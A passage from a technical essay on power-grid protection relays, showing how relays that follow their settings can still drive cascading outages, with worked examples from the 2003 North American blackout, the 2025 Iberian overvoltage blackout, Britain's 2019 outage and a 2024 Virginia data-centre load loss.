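If a trip on load like the one at Sammis were a misoperation, it would be an unnecessary trip without a fault. Whether it was one depends on what "as intended" refers to. If it refers to the purpose of zone 3, which is backup during faults, the trip was not as intended. If it refers to the behaviour that engineers specified, the relay operated correctly, which was the task force's view in 2004. The word "unnecessary" doesn't decide the matter, because some protection is supposed to trip without a fault.

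PRC-023, a standard introduced since then, would settle many cases. It governs how much load a relay must tolerate and contains a limit like the one NERC recommended after the blackout. If a relay tripped at a load below that limit, its owner would struggle to defend the setting and would probably have to report a misoperation caused by an incorrect setting.

A relay can meet NERC's recommendation and still trip on load. Suppose the owner of Sammis-Star had used a circular zone at 85 degrees and set it to just meet the recommendation, which was no trip at 150 per cent of 2,193 amperes, 85 per cent voltage and a load angle of 30 degrees. The relay's reach would have been about 51 ohms at 30 degrees and about 69 ohms at 45 degrees. Just before the line tripped, its apparent impedance was between about 63 and 70 ohms. The relay would not have tripped at a load angle of 30 degrees, but it probably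 would have at 45. In that case, the owner could have argued that the relay had operated as intended.

Owners still apply the standard differently. A guide meant to help them apply the load criteria more consistently and accurately was awaiting approval in July 2026, according to *NERC SPCWG Activities Report to ERCOT SPWG* (Ndusorouwa, 2026), an update from NERC's protection working group to its Texas counterpart.

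Under NERC's standard, owners must review the operations of their protection, identify misoperations, look for the causes and plan corrections. If an owner classes a trip as correct, it has no duty to find a cause or correct anything. The owner of the breaker that opened generally makes the first judgement. That owner knows what the setting was for but may know little about what the trip did to the rest of the grid.

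### What the misoperation rate leaves out

ReliabilityFirst's *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025) defines the misoperation rate as the number of misoperations as a percentage of all protection operations. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports 1,085 misoperations out of 19,370 operations across North America in 2024, a rate of 5.6 per cent, down from 6.4 per cent in 2020. In Texas the rate rose from 4.6 per cent in 2024 to 6.0 per cent in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). In the West, WECC reports 53 misoperations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 per cent.

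Incorrect settings are the most common cause of misoperations. They accounted for 26 per cent of the 2024 misoperations in NERC's count, and for 41 per cent of those in the West in WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025). In an analysis of NERC data by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. This imbalance is to be expected if engineers set relays to trip even when a fault is fairly unlikely, so it doesn't by itself mean that they have chosen badly.

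The misoperation rate can't measure how often correctly set relays harm the grid. If owners classed trips like those in the 2003 cascade as correct, each would count as an operation but not as a misoperation, so a cascade in which every relay followed its setting would slightly lower the rate.

The misoperation rate can also rise when good luck or good maintenance reduces the number of operations. In the Northeast, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024, while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, so the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 per cent. Had operations stayed at 1,752, it would have been 10.9 per cent. NERC thinks operations probably fell because of milder conditions, better vegetation control or new equipment. It attributes the extra misoperations partly to flooding and repeated failures of the same equipment, and partly to a change in one company's reporting criteria.

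WECC points out that the misoperation rate does not capture how severe misoperations are or how they affect the system. NERC now also gives each misoperation an impact score between about 0.3 and 1, based on its voltage class, equipment type, cause and category. The score estimates how much harm that kind of misoperation tends to do. It doesn't count the customers who lost power or the lines that tripped next.

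Counts of larger events come closer to measuring consequences. Of the 60 transmission events in 2024 that met NERC's reporting criteria, 34 (57 per cent) involved a misoperation. That share is roughly ten times the overall misoperation rate, so misoperations seem to matter much more than their frequency suggests, though the figure doesn't establish that they caused those events or made them worse. A relay that correctly followed a harmful setting would also not appear among the 34. In Texas, where the misoperation rate rose in 2025, a misoperation contributed to only one event categorized under NERC's process.

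NERC plans to publish the first of a series of detailed annual analyses by the end of 2026. According to Ndusorouwa, it will focus on incorrect settings and relay failures. In these cases, either the setting was wrong or the relay didn't follow it. A setting like the one at Sammis would fall into this group only if its owner had reported it as incorrect.

### Whether "misspecified" is only hindsight

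A protection engineer could reasonably object to calling the Sammis setting misspecified, because every setting is a compromise and looks bad when its disadvantages appear. Suppose that once in 1,000 years, a long zone 3 reach on a certain line would clear a fault that everything else had missed, preventing a loss of 100. That is an average of 0.1 a year. Suppose the long reach would also trip the line needlessly under extreme load once in 500 years, causing a loss of 20, or 0.04 a year on average. The engineer should then choose the long reach, knowing that it will probably trip a healthy line one day. The decision will still have been sound even though that trip hurts the grid.

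This objection is right about blame, because even a careful engineer can write a misspecified rule, one that gives the wanted result in the cases its designer considered but not in others. No one can study every state of a large grid, so almost any fixed setting will give a bad result in some state. Calling a setting misspecified is informative only if the claim includes a particular condition in which the setting fails, and some idea of how likely that condition is and how much harm the failure would do.

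Engineers could have known part of this beforehand for the zone 3 settings of 2003. They could have checked on paper the margins that NERC later found inadequate, using the rating, a reduced voltage and a plausible load angle, without predicting which lines would fail or when. Many regions had already stopped using zone 3 on high-voltage lines, though the West Wing event soon gave some support to those who disputed its removal.

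The loss from a needless trip was much harder to estimate. If the trip in the example causes a loss of 100 instead of 20, the average loss rises to 0.2 a year and the long reach is the wrong choice. An engineer setting the relay at Sammis could work out the loss from tripping that line on a healthy grid. On a weakened grid, the loss also depended on the settings of relays on other lines in Ohio and Michigan, some of which belonged to other companies.

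## How one correct trip brings on the next

When a relay trips, it changes the currents and voltages that other relays measure. If a measurement passes another relay's setting, that relay trips too, and the measurements change again. In 2003 the trips in this chain were mostly on heavily loaded lines. High voltage drove the chain in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, and it tends to rise further when customers are disconnected.

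### Overload on three parallel lines

Suppose three identical lines supply a city with 240 megawatts, 80 on each, and the relay on each line trips above 110. A fault takes out one line. The city still uses 240 megawatts, so the other two lines carry 120 each. Both relays trip, and the city loses all 240 megawatts although the fault damaged only one line.

If operators or an automatic device disconnect 30 megawatts of customers before the two relays act, each remaining line carries 105 megawatts and stays in service. The other 210 megawatts of customers keep their supply. Disconnecting 20 megawatts would be just enough. Waiting means that many more customers must be disconnected. If one of the two relays trips slightly before the other, the last line has to carry 240 megawatts, and keeping it in service requires disconnecting at least 130.

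In general, if n equal lines share a load D and k of them are out of service, each of the others carries

D / (n − k)

The three lines can survive the loss of one as long as D is no more than 220 megawatts. If D is 216, the remaining two carry 108 each and nobody loses power. If D is 222, they carry 111 each, which is over the limit of 110, and everyone loses power. Before the fault, each relay measures 72 megawatts in the first case and 74 in the second. Both are far below 110, so a relay's measurement of its own line doesn't show how close the whole group is to failing.

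With more lines, the first loss is easier to absorb, but each further loss adds more load to each remaining line. If ten lines carry 80 megawatts each, the remaining lines would each carry 89 after one loss, 100 after two and 114 after three, at which point all seven would trip. On a real grid, a lost line's load divides according to impedance, so one neighbouring line may pick up most of it and trip alone, as Sammis-Star did in 2003.

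### Why losing a generator can raise the voltage

High voltage can spread trips through a grid whose lines have plenty of spare capacity. A generator that absorbs reactive power holds the voltage down, so losing it lets the voltage rise. If it delivers P megawatts and absorbs Q megavars over a path with resistance R and reactance X, the earlier formula for voltage drop gives a change at its station of roughly

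ΔV ≈ (X·Q − R·P) / V

The first large trip in Spain removed 355 megawatts of generation that was absorbing 165 megavars. With illustrative values of 20 ohms for X and 2 ohms for R, and a starting voltage of 418 kilovolts, the formula gives a rise of about 6 kilovolts. The actual rise at the substation was similar. *Incidente en el Sistema Eléctrico Peninsular Español el 28 de abril* (2025), a report by Red Eléctrica, which operates Spain's transmission grid, puts the voltage there below 418 kilovolts before the trip and at 424 afterwards.

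The trip also reduces the load on the lines that carried the plant's power. A high-voltage line acts partly as a long capacitor, which produces reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage. Its reactance absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of the current. A 400-kilovolt line with 30 ohms of reactance absorbs about 90 megavars at 1,000 amperes but only about 22 at 500. If the current halves, nearly 70 megavars that the line used to absorb remain on the grid and push the voltage up.

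Suppose several plants trip at 435 kilovolts, and each loss raises the voltage for the others by 6 kilovolts. If the voltage starts at 428, the grid can lose one plant and settle at 434. If it starts at 430, the same loss takes it to 436, and the next plant trips and raises the voltage again. The trips continue unless something absorbs more reactive power before the next relay acts.

### Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025

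At 12:33 that day, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. More than 50 million people were without electricity, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and up to 16 in parts of Spain, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), an account of the investigators' final report. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission system operators, had convened the investigators, a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators. The panel's press briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first there caused by overvoltage.

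The voltage was not high half an hour earlier. Between 12:03 and 12:08, and again between 12:19 and 12:22, power and voltage oscillated across the grid. Spanish and French operators damped the oscillations by reducing exports and putting transmission lines back into service. Both measures reduced the power each line carried, which also raised the voltage. When the voltage dipped during the oscillations, Red Eléctrica disconnected some of its shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. By 12:32 the oscillations had died down and the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid was below 420.

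Voltage then began to rise at many substations. Large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and smaller ones cut theirs or disconnected, removing another 208 megawatts. Local distribution networks drew about 317 megawatts more from the transmission grid, partly because rooftop solar had tripped on high voltage. Larger trips followed within a minute.

| Time | What happened |
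|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to France open |
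| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips and the system collapses |

The three groups of trips add up to 2,010 megawatts. The last group may have been larger than the table shows, since Red Eléctrica estimated from the fall in frequency that the system had lost about 1,150 megawatts in 0.65 seconds. Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

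The link between the trips in Granada and Badajoz is less certain than the link between Badajoz and the later trips. The Badajoz trips came nineteen seconds after the one in Granada, and Red Eléctrica describes the voltage at one of the Badajoz substations as nearly steady during that time. But the third group began to disconnect less than a second after Badajoz, as one would expect if the trips were now raising the voltage faster than anything could lower it.

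The overvoltage was also brief. The voltage in Spain exceeded 1.1 times its nominal value for 16 seconds, according to a passage of the panel's final report that a legal blog reprinted as *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Europe's scale for classifying incidents counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout did not count as one.

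### The gap between the operating limit and the trip

Operators in most of continental Europe keep the 400-kilovolt grid between 380 and 420 kilovolts. Spain allowed up to 435, a figure its regulator, the CNMC, confirmed to the panel. Accounts differ on how long the grid could stay that high. ENTSO-E's briefing says such values may occur occasionally. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by an American electric power research institute, takes the regulator's interpretation to permit continuous operation at those voltages.

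| Voltage on the 400-kV grid | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 420 kV | Upper operating limit in Portugal and most of continental Europe |
| 435 kV | Upper operating limit in Spain, and the level up to which older Spanish plants must stay connected |
| 440 kV | Level that newer Spanish plants must withstand for at least 60 minutes |
| 480 kV | Level that newer Spanish plants must withstand briefly |

An older plant could therefore trip as soon as the grid went above its normal operating range. A newer plant set to trip at 440 kilovolts had a margin of 5 kilovolts above that range, less than the rise that followed the Granada trip. With an operating limit of 420 kilovolts, the older plant would have had a margin of 15 kilovolts and the newer one 20.

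A lower maximum voltage helps only if operators keep to it. Three weeks after the Iberian blackout, North Macedonia's operator ran its grid above 420 kilovolts. ENTSO-E (2026) reports that every transformer between the 400- and 110-kilovolt networks tripped, causing a blackout there too.

The narrow gap explains why a cascade could continue once the voltage was near 435 kilovolts. It doesn't explain the first trip, when the voltage on the 400-kilovolt side was below 418 kilovolts. The breaker that opened was on the transformer's 220-kilovolt side, where the voltage could be much higher in relative terms.

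Many Spanish wind and solar plants share a collector substation, where a transformer raises the voltage of their power from 220 to 400 kilovolts. A device called a tap changer adjusts the transformer's ratio to hold the 220-kilovolt side steady. According to EPRI, the tap changer typically waits 10 to 60 seconds before its first adjustment so that it doesn't react to every fluctuation. On 28 April the voltage sometimes rose by more than 15 kilovolts in 30 seconds.

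For example, suppose the tap changer has set the ratio to hold the collector side at 230 kilovolts while the grid side is at 390. If the grid side rises to 418 before the tap changer moves, the collector side rises in proportion to

230 × 418 / 390 ≈ 246.5 kilovolts

The upper operating limit on Spain's 220-kilovolt network is about 245 kilovolts. A relay on the collector side could therefore detect an overvoltage while the 400-kilovolt grid was still 17 kilovolts below its limit. Red Eléctrica and EPRI both favour this explanation for the first trip, but they infer it, because detailed recordings are missing for much of the equipment that tripped early.

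### Plants that absorbed less as the voltage rose

A plant in voltage-control mode absorbs more reactive power when the voltage rises, which counteracts the loop. Spanish rules instead required wind and solar plants to run at a fixed power factor, which keeps the ratio of reactive to active power constant. At a power factor of 0.98, a plant producing 100 megawatts absorbs about 20 megavars. If it halves its output, it absorbs only about 10, even if the voltage is rising.

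At that power factor, the 500 megawatts that large plants cut after 12:32 would have removed about 100 megavars of absorption, more than half of what the Granada trip removed, although no relay had acted. The cuts were also fast, because solar plants can change their output within seconds when a market schedule or price changes, and Spain had no general limit on how quickly they could do so.

EPRI calls Spain "almost unique" among grids with this much wind and solar power because it runs those plants at a fixed power factor. Most others stopped doing this ten to twenty years ago. Most of the plants were following the regulations, but Red Eléctrica found that 22 per cent of those under these rules did not hold the required power factor, mainly plants with low output.

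Gas, nuclear, coal and large hydroelectric plants did have to control voltage. The panel found that several large units had reached the required level of reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time and faced no financial penalty for falling short. Portugal's plants had followed their requirements closely, according to Red Eléctrica's *El Expert Panel europeo confirma la secuencia de hechos* (2025).

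A unit could meet the Spanish requirement and still do nothing to limit the voltage rise. Its reactive power was sampled every five minutes, and it complied if 75 per cent of the samples in an hour were adequate. A unit could miss its target for 15 minutes in every hour and still comply, but the voltage rise that led to the blackout took less than 90 seconds.

About 58 per cent of the shunt reactors' capacity was in service at 12:32. The rest could have absorbed more reactive power, but operators had to connect it by hand and did not have time. The panel recommended automatic switching for the reactors and voltage-control mode for generators wherever possible. By April 2026, plants totalling 12.5 gigawatts had joined Spain's new voltage-control service, including 4.5 gigawatts from renewables, cogeneration and waste, according to Red Eléctrica's *28 de abril, un año después* (2026).

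### Why load shedding ran and could not stop it

Automatic load shedding, which responds to low frequency, worked as designed in both countries. When the frequency fell to 49.5 hertz, the Spanish scheme began to disconnect pumped-storage stations, which were using power to pump water uphill. That removed about 2,000 megawatts of demand, and another 588 megawatts followed at 49.3 hertz. At 49 hertz, the scheme began to disconnect industrial and other customers.

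The frequency began to fall clearly only after the three groups of trips, when Spain and Portugal were already about to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. In the seconds before that, the problem was voltage, and the load-shedding relays did not respond to voltage. A low-voltage load-shedding scheme, which Ohio lacked in 2003, would not have helped either, because the voltage was too high.

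When the shedding did start, it helped the frequency, because the grid was short of active power. But the grid also had too much reactive power, and disconnecting customers removed load that had been absorbing some of it and left the lines carrying less. Red Eléctrica concluded that the shedding raised the voltage and aggravated the problem, mainly in the northern half of the country. EPRI says only that it may have done so.

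Load shedding would have saved most of the city in the three-line example because it would have fixed the only problem. In Spain, a scheme would have had to replace the lost generation and absorb reactive power at the same time. The direct-current link to France added to the shortage because operators had put it in a mode that kept exporting 1,000 megawatts almost to the end. More rotating generators would have slowed the fall in frequency, but the panel's simulations showed that this alone would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

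### Settings that broke the rules and settings that followed them

The panel found that many protection settings "diverged from applicable requirements" or "were not aligned with system needs", according to ENTSO-E's briefing. The owner of a setting that diverged from requirements can correct it without any change in the rules. If a setting complied and still helped to bring down the grid, the rule itself needs attention.

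Some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the level the rules required them to withstand. Others tripped immediately, without the delay that would have let a brief voltage rise pass. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* (2026) reports that at least 10 disconnections did not meet the requirements. Red Eléctrica, citing the same final report, counts at least nine incorrect disconnections, all while the transmission voltage was within limits. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing.

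A solar plant in Cáceres, producing 37.5 megawatts and connected to the 220-kilovolt grid, is an unusually clear case. Its owner declared that it had tripped below 253 kilovolts, the voltage it should have withstood for an hour.

Other equipment may have followed the rules and still tripped too readily. An older plant that disconnected just above 435 kilovolts had complied, because it was required to stay connected only up to that voltage. The panel also proposed requiring small solar systems to stay connected through high voltage, which suggests that the existing rules did not ensure this. Demand from distribution networks rose by 317 megawatts, partly because rooftop solar was lost. That increase is nearly as large as the loss in Granada, and operators could neither monitor nor control most of the rooftop systems.

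The boundary between the groups depends partly on measurement error. Suppose an engineer sets a relay to trip immediately at exactly 435 kilovolts, but its instrument transformer reads 1 per cent high. The relay will trip when the real voltage is about 431 kilovolts, in breach of the rule, even though its setting looks compliant. Red Eléctrica says that 435 and 440 kilovolts are minimum withstand levels and were never meant as settings. It says that relays should have a suitable delay and a margin above these levels that typically exceeds 2 per cent, which would put the settings above about 444 and 449 kilovolts.

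Trips at the collector substations are harder to classify. The requirement for newer plants refers to the voltage where they connect to the transmission grid. A 220-kilovolt relay behind that point can disconnect plants that were supposed to stay connected while protecting its own equipment from a real overvoltage. By the three tests of a correct trip, the relay may have followed its setting, and the setting may have been what the owner wanted, but the trip was bad for the grid. The panel found that the voltage control design in some of these local networks did not suit the system's needs.

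No one can say how many of the 2,010 megawatts belong in each group. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the last group of trips disconnected. It recommended that grid operators check protection settings against the needs of the system and investigate every unexpected disconnection in normal operation, so that they find bad settings before the grid is under stress.

### The dispute over whether plants tripped wrongly

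Red Eléctrica maintains that the first plants to trip should have stayed connected. The transmission voltage was below 418 kilovolts in Granada and, according to the available data, also within limits in Badajoz. If the owners' tap changers were too slow for the changing voltage, the company considers that a problem inside the plants. It also blames the conventional plants that absorbed too little reactive power, and cites simulations in the final report, by panel members from outside the company, in which there was no blackout when those plants absorbed more. A year after the event, Red Eléctrica said the official reports had shown that it "did not fail" ("no falló").

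The generating companies blame the way the operator prepared and ran the grid. García, Riera and colleagues (2025) made the companies' case in *Análisis de los acontecimientos que condujeron al cero eléctrico*, using data from members of AELEC, an association of power companies. The members reported no incorrect trips at their plants. About 2,000 megawatts had disconnected within 20 seconds, across dozens of substations and plants with different technologies and owners. García and colleagues considered simultaneous failures on that scale unlikely without a systemic cause.

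They proposed that the cause was a lack of conventional plants to control voltage. Fewer thermal units were running than on any other day that year, and they were concentrated in the north. A gas plant scheduled for the south had become unavailable the evening before, and Red Eléctrica decided not to replace it. AELEC's members also estimated that the measures against the oscillations had added more than 3,000 megavars of reactive power, exhausting the remaining capacity to absorb it. García and colleagues call their conclusions preliminary and say a proper calculation requires data only Red Eléctrica has.

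EPRI's review, which Iberdrola and Endesa sponsored, supports part of this case. It describes overvoltage disconnections during otherwise normal operation as symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control. It also notes that third parties controlled the collector equipment that tripped early in the cascade. A generating company could therefore truthfully say that its own relays had worked properly even though someone else's had disconnected its plant.

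Much of the disagreement about the first trips comes from measuring the voltage in different places. The operator judges a trip by the voltage on the transmission grid, where the requirement applies. The owner of the collector substation needs to protect equipment on the other side of the transformer from the voltage there. That voltage can be harmfully high while the transmission voltage is 418 kilovolts, which is within limits, so the transmission reading does not prove that the relay malfunctioned. Even so, a real overvoltage at the collector does not excuse a design that lets it disconnect several hundred megawatts.

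The simulations also do not establish who was responsible for the shortage of reactive power. They support Red Eléctrica's claim that better performance from the units already running could have prevented the blackout, but scheduling more units could have provided the same absorption. García and colleagues report that after the blackout, Red Eléctrica ran about 10 more conventional units in the middle of the day, and voltage fluctuations fell by 37 to 52 per cent. This shows that extra units helped, but an operator is entitled to assume when planning that existing units will do what the rules require.

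On 22 April the voltage at some places in the southwest rose by around 20 kilovolts in less than two minutes, to more than 440 kilovolts. Rouco, Lobato and Echavarren, of Comillas university in Madrid, report that overvoltage protection disconnected 10 substations belonging to the railway company Adif, and that a refinery in Cartagena also lost its connection. According to García and colleagues, several plants that tripped that day tripped again in the first seconds of the blackout. So before the blackout, the operator had evidence that its voltage control was weak, and the owners of those plants had reason to check their protection settings.

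Red Eléctrica also argues that the blackout went far beyond the usual planning standard of surviving any single loss. In its report, it counts twelve successive losses, or N-12. But the earlier trips helped cause the later ones, so the twelve losses were not independent. The three-line example also ends with three lines out of service, yet it fails the single-loss standard because the first loss leads to the other two.

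The generating companies' argument about simultaneous failures has a similar weakness, because badly set relays can also trip together. A threshold that is too low, or a missing delay, can go unnoticed for years until the voltage rises across a region. Dozens of sound installations are very unlikely to break by chance within the same 20 seconds, so the trips are good evidence of a common cause, which could have been poor voltage control, similar mistakes in the settings, or both.

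## When many devices share the same setting

Devices with the same setting can trip together even if none of them affects the others, because one disturbance can push all their measurements past the threshold at once. Needlessly disconnecting a 1-megawatt generator barely affects a national grid, but disconnecting 1,000 of them in the same second has the same effect as losing a large power station.

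Suppose 1,000 such generators each trip needlessly in one disturbance out of 100. If their trips are independent, a disturbance removes 10 megawatts on average and almost never more than 25. But if all the relays have the same threshold and receive the same signal, one disturbance in 100 removes all 1,000 megawatts and the rest remove nothing. The average loss is still 10 megawatts, and each owner still sees one needless trip in 100 disturbances.

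For N generators of 1 megawatt, each with a probability p of tripping, the standard deviation of the total loss is

σ = √( N·p·(1 − p)·[1 + (N − 1)·ρ] )

where ρ is the correlation between any two trips. In the example, σ is about 3 megawatts if the trips are independent and about 100 if they always coincide. Even a correlation of 0.1 raises it to 32 megawatts, ten times the independent figure.

How many devices receive the same signal depends on what they measure. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a synchronized grid, so a rapid fall in frequency reaches generators across a whole country. A voltage dip fades with distance from the fault, but it can still reach many devices if they are close together.

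### Protection against a loss of mains

Many small solar, wind and gas generators connect to local distribution networks. If a fault cuts such a network off from the main grid, the generators may keep supplying it as an island. People near the equipment could then get a shock, and an automatic breaker could reconnect the island while its voltage was out of step with the grid's, damaging the generators. Loss-of-mains protection is meant to shut the generators down when an island forms.

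One kind of relay trips when frequency changes too quickly. An island rarely has exactly as much generation as demand, and its frequency changes at a rate of roughly

df/dt ≈ f₀·ΔP / (2·E)

where f₀ is the normal frequency, ΔP is the imbalance in megawatts, and E is the energy stored in rotating machines, in megawatt-seconds. With 60 megawatt-seconds stored and a shortage of 5 megawatts, the frequency of a 50-hertz island falls by about 2 hertz per second. Britain's traditional threshold was 0.125 hertz per second, which would detect an imbalance of only 0.3 megawatts on that island.

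A whole grid can also reach this rate. One that stores 200,000 megawatt-seconds reaches it after losing 1,000 megawatts of generation. If wind, solar and imports replace heavy turbines and the stored energy falls to 150,000 megawatt-seconds, losing 750 megawatts is enough. *An analysis of the August 9th 2019 GB transmission system* (2021) therefore treats the relays' threshold as a practical limit on how fast the frequency of the whole system may change.

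The other kind of relay, called vector shift, trips when the timing of the voltage wave jumps from one cycle to the next. Losing the mains can cause such a jump, but so can a short circuit on a nearby transmission line.

### Britain on 9 August 2019

At 16:52:33 on 9 August 2019, lightning struck a 400-kilovolt line north of London. Protection cleared the fault in less than a tenth of a second, and the line was back in service 20 seconds later. According to the *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020) by Ofgem, Britain's energy regulator, about 150 megawatts of small generation tripped on vector shift protection. Almost simultaneously, unstable controls cut the output of the Hornsea 1 offshore wind farm by 737 megawatts, and a steam turbine at the Little Barford gas plant tripped because its speed sensors gave conflicting readings, removing another 244 megawatts.

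Frequency then fell faster than 0.125 hertz per second, and another 350 to 430 megawatts of small generation disconnected. The lower figure brings the total loss to 1,481 megawatts, while the system operator had reserves for about 1,000.

The vector shift trips may have set off the second group. On the example grid with 200,000 megawatt-seconds, losing only the wind farm and the steam turbine gives a rate of 0.123 hertz per second. Adding the 150 megawatts lost in the vector shift trips raises it to 0.141, past the threshold. The real rate varied from place to place, so we can't tell from this calculation which loss was decisive.

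Reserves stopped the fall at 49.1 hertz. About a minute after the lightning, a gas turbine at Little Barford tripped, removing 210 megawatts of generation, and frequency fell again. At 48.8 hertz, automatic load shedding disconnected 1.15 million customers, who accounted for 892 megawatts of demand. The transmission grid's load dropped by only 350 megawatts, which implies that about 550 megawatts of small generation was lost at the same time. Disconnecting part of a local network also disconnects the generators on it, and the Energy Emergencies Executive Committee's *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020), a report by government, the regulator and industry, gives load shedding as the most likely reason for the loss.

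| Small generation lost | Apparent cause |
|---|---|
| 150 MW | Vector shift protection |
| 350–430 MW | Rate-of-change protection |
| 100 MW | Unknown |
| 200 MW (net) | Protection or controls acting at 49 hertz |
| 550 MW | Probably load shedding |

Ofgem estimates the total loss from small generators at 1,300 to 1,500 megawatts and sees a significant possibility that it exceeded the 1,378 megawatts lost from the two large plants. No one had metered the small generators in real time. The operator noticed that about 500 megawatts more was flowing into local networks. It used a simulation to attribute 150 of those megawatts to vector shift relays, and attributed the rest to rate-of-change relays. The local network companies could account for 462 megawatts in all, according to National Grid ESO's *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019). A separate simulation suggested 580.

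Trains that shared a setting also failed together. When frequency dropped below 49 hertz, 29 trains of two related classes shut down and were stranded, and 22 needed a technician to restart them. Customers had their electricity back within 45 minutes, but the rail disruption lasted into Sunday.

### A known risk that planners undercounted

The committee says the rate-of-change protection "worked as intended", while Ofgem says the generators tripped unnecessarily. Both are right about small generators with the old threshold, because their relays followed a permitted setting but tripped when the mains had not been lost. Other trips may have come from settings that broke the rules. Generators above 5 megawatts should already have had a less sensitive setting, and Ofgem suspected that some owners had not updated their low-frequency protection. It also received evidence that some manufacturers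 had built settings into power electronics without the owners' knowledge.

Six years earlier, an industry working group had warned of this kind of cascade in NESO's *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2013). A large loss of generation could trip small generators on rate of change of frequency and end in load shedding. Up to 9 gigawatts of capacity could be at risk, though the real figure was smaller because not all of it ran at once or had the same protection. Owners or installers chose the final settings, and nobody kept a central record of them. In May 2016 a single transmission fault in the southwest set off vector shift relays and disconnected about 400 megawatts of generation.

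The operator therefore estimated the risk and spent about £40 million a year reducing it, by running extra rotating plant or limiting the largest possible single loss. On 9 August it had held a group of generators near Saltend, in northeast England, to 969 megawatts so that losing them would not set off the rate-of-change relays.

Ofgem found that a fault on both circuits of the line to Saltend would also have tripped small generators with vector shift protection. The combined loss would then have set off the rate-of-change relays, removing at least 1,600 megawatts in all. The operator's policy was to cover vector shift losses only when risk was higher, such as during lightning, or when it was economic. More than 2,000 lightning strikes hit mainland Britain in the two hours before 17:00, yet the reserves covered little more than the loss of Saltend alone. Ofgem did not find that the operator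 had broken a requirement in a way that contributed to the outage, but it thought the operator could have been more proactive about small generators.

A planning rule that covers the largest single loss works if other losses are unlikely to happen at the same time. Here the lightning that disconnected a large plant could also trip hundreds of small ones, so planners should have counted all of these losses as one.

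### Changing thousands of settings

In 2014 Britain's distribution rules raised the rate-of-change threshold for generators of 5 megawatts and above to 1 hertz per second, sustained for at least half a second. The working group's later report, NESO's *Frequency Changes during Large Disturbances and their Impact on the Total System* (2017), recommended the same setting for smaller new generators and advised against using vector shift as loss-of-mains protection. On the example grid, a loss would have to reach 8,000 megawatts to trip relays with the new setting.

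The change will leave more real islands undetected. On the small island above, the imbalance would have to exceed 2.4 megawatts, instead of 0.3, for the relay to detect it. Researchers at the University of Strathclyde estimated that if all the affected generators below 5 megawatts adopted the new setting, undetected islands would rise from 0.17 to 57 a year. The estimated annual risk of injury or death to an individual would rise from less than one in a billion to about one in 2.8 million.

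The working group considered these figures very pessimistic. It knew of no documented case in 25 years of a breaker reconnecting an island out of step, although nobody seems to have tried to record such cases. Vector shift relays were worse than rate-of-change relays at detecting real islands, so the group expected that replacing them with rate-of-change relays would reduce the overall danger, even with a higher threshold.

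A programme to change existing smaller generators began in 2019. National Grid ESO's *Window One Report* lists 1,933 approved applications in the first round, covering 4,352 megawatts, with about £6 million in payments to owners. The third round added 943 applications and 1,457 megawatts, according to the *Window 3 Report*. These figures are for approvals, not completed changes, and a significant number of sites were still outstanding after the fifth round. Electricity North West's *Accelerated loss of mains (LoM) change programme* set owners a deadline of 31 August 2022 and warned that those who missed it might lose their connection. The *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025*, from the national system operator NESO, credits the programme with "significant advancements".

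The new settings would probably have prevented the load shedding in 2019. Without the 500 megawatts lost to vector shift and rate-of-change relays, the initial loss would have been 981 megawatts, just within the reserves. The later trips at Little Barford would have raised the total to 1,378 megawatts. In the actual event, the frequency stopped falling at 49.1 hertz after a loss of 1,481 megawatts, so with the smaller loss it would probably have stayed above 48.8 hertz, where load shedding began. The frequency could still have fallen below its normal limit, because the reserves delivered less than their providers had promised.

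### Three dips and out in Virginia

At about 19:00 on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester, which diverts voltage surges into the ground, failed on a 230-kilovolt line in the eastern United States. Stradford (2025), of the consultancy TRC, places the event in Virginia. According to NERC's *Incident Review*, data centres drawing about 1,500 megawatts stopped taking power from the grid, although no utility equipment had disconnected them.

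The arrester left a permanent short circuit, but the line's breakers closed again automatically, as they would after a temporary fault. Each attempt reconnected the short circuit and cut the voltage nearby to between 25 and 40 per cent of normal until protection opened the breakers again. The utility had set the breakers at each end to reclose three times. Both ends closed together on the first attempt, but one closed about five seconds before the other on the next two. The original fault and these attempts produced six dips in 82 seconds.

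| Time after the first fault | Cause of the dip | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Arrester fails | 42 ms |
| 0.5 s | Both ends reclose | 66 ms |
| 15.9 s | One end recloses for the second time | 58 ms |
| 21.3 s | The other end recloses for the second time | 50 ms |
| 76.2 s | One end recloses for the third time | 66 ms |
| 81.7 s | The other end recloses for the third time | 59 ms |

A data centre can't let its computers lose power even for a few cycles, so when the voltage dips, an uninterruptible power supply takes over. Systems with batteries usually return the load to the grid soon after the voltage recovers. Some systems instead use a flywheel to carry the load while a diesel engine starts, and staff typically have to return that load to the grid by hand.

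Many of the data centres also counted voltage dips. Their controls typically moved the load to backup power after three dips within a minute and kept it there until staff reconnected it. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. About 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid at that moment and stayed off for hours.

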